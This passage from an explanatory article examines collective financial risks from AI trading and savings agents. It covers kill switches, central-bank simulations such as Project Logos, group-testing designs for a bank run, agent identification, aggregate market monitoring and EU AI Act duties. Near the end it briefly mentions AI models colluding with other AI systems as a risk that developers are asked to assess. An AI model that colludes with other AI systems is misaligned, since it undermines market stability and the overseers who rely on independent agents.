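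Some of the experts also worried that a kill switch could disrupt essential services, for instance by shutting down a system that payments nationwide depend on. Even in a crash, switching off every trading agent would remove the buyers as well as the sellers. The 2010 flash crash became worse when many firms' automatic safeguards withdrew them from the market. A limit on the size or speed of sales would avoid part of this problem by leaving buyers in place.

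In May 2026, British members of parliament proposed an amendment that could let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*. The government had not endorsed it at that point. Such a power might stop a dangerous system, but it would be a blunt response to harm from thousands of agents that are each working properly.

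### Testing agents together

Regulators need to know which combinations of agents are dangerous before they can choose sensible limits. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks) jointly run Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the project could show which design features cause agents to trade alike. It could also test whether agents behave better when their goals include public aims, such as keeping the market stable.

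A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, but the Bank rejected this in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

A useful group test would change one thing at a time. For the savings assistants, testers could give the same alarming report to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, then hide each agent's transfers from the others, and then use a mix of models. If only hiding the transfers prevented the bank run, the agents were reacting to one another. A shared misreading of the report would be the more likely cause if only mixing the models prevented it. Testers could then check whether a delay or varied instructions also prevented the bank run.

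A group test can become outdated when a developer changes its model. Members of the Bank's consortium noted that outside suppliers often update their systems at short notice, which could change the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day. Important group tests would therefore need repeating after major updates.

Within one organisation, developers can also name a safety lead, but agents that belong to different people have no common manager to appoint one.

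### Identifying agents and watching whole markets

A bank that sees a thousand transfers needs to know whether they come from a thousand separate decisions or from one agent design. It may not even know that an agent made them. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Some firms have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

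An identification system could attach to each order a verified record of the customer, the agent's provider and the limits of the agent's authority. This would help settle disputes and let a bank slow one faulty group of agents without blocking the rest. If the record also included the underlying model, regulators could see how many transactions depended on it. But agents on different models may use the same risk rule, so identifying the model would not reveal every danger. Breeden also warned that AI companies and payment systems might develop incompatible standards, leaving each with only part of the information.

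A supervisor could monitor AI agents' trading without access to every customer's transactions. Kohli proposes that each platform add up its agents' trades and use encryption to combine the totals, so that the supervisor sees only the market-wide sum, with random noise added to protect privacy. In simulated economies, an index based on this sum, market prices and an estimate of how much trades move prices explained 56 per cent of the variation in later tail losses, while the concentration of AI providers explained none of it. The method worked well with data from a million clients or more, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered a trading limit on an extra 23 per cent of days.

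Incident reports could reveal harms that such an index misses, if someone recognises the pattern. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) classifies Breeden's warning as a hazard because no harm had occurred. An actual collective harm may be harder to record. Each bank might report an unusual day of withdrawals, and each AI company might correctly report no malfunction. A reporting system would have to collect near misses from many firms and compare their timing to find the connection.

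### What exists in late 2026

Financial supervisors are already responsible for managing some collective effects, whether or not AI is involved. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* on AI explains that firms' collective behaviour can put the financial system at risk even when regulators supervise each firm well. No comparable authority watches for the combined effect of agents on wages or of automation on demand, although central banks and finance ministries can respond to a slump.

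| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Bearing on collective harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market circuit breakers | In force on major exchanges | Cover any rapid fall, but act late |
| AI-specific market kill switch | Under study in the UK | Would cover faulty or synchronised trading |
| Tests of agents in groups | Research at central banks and elsewhere | Direct, but no general legal requirement |
| Reports on important outside suppliers to UK financial firms | Required from 18 March 2027 | Could reveal dependence on the same provider |
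| Sharing of experience with advanced AI among major UK financial firms | Running since July 2026 | Could reveal common problems |
| Agent identification | No common standard | Needed to trace agents across firms |
| Tax on each automated task | A proposal | Would address lost demand |

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), which covers the committee's November meeting, includes the supplier reports and the sharing forum. The committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. It also said that Britain's existing regime for critical suppliers would only partially address some AI risks. Most of these measures would help more if a shared provider went offline than if all the agents kept working and sold at once.

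Most financial firms have not yet given agents much freedom, so regulators have some time to prepare. In an October survey by British regulators, 80 per cent of responding firms used agents to support decisions under human control, and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits. Only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to expand as agents gain more authority. International regulators on the Financial Stability Board have also drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI use, including testing and incident management.

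The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than economists do, as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect a whole city or industry, so a bank run caused by thousands of assistants running on one leading model might qualify. Under an accompanying voluntary code, developers should also consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them.

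But the Act places these duties on each model's developer, who cannot see how rival models behave or how all its customers have set up their agents. The sell-off in Kohli's simulation fits the definition poorly because it came mainly from shared risk rules, which could run on much simpler software. Lower wages caused by thousands of separate decisions to automate would fit even less well, because no one model would be the source of the risk.
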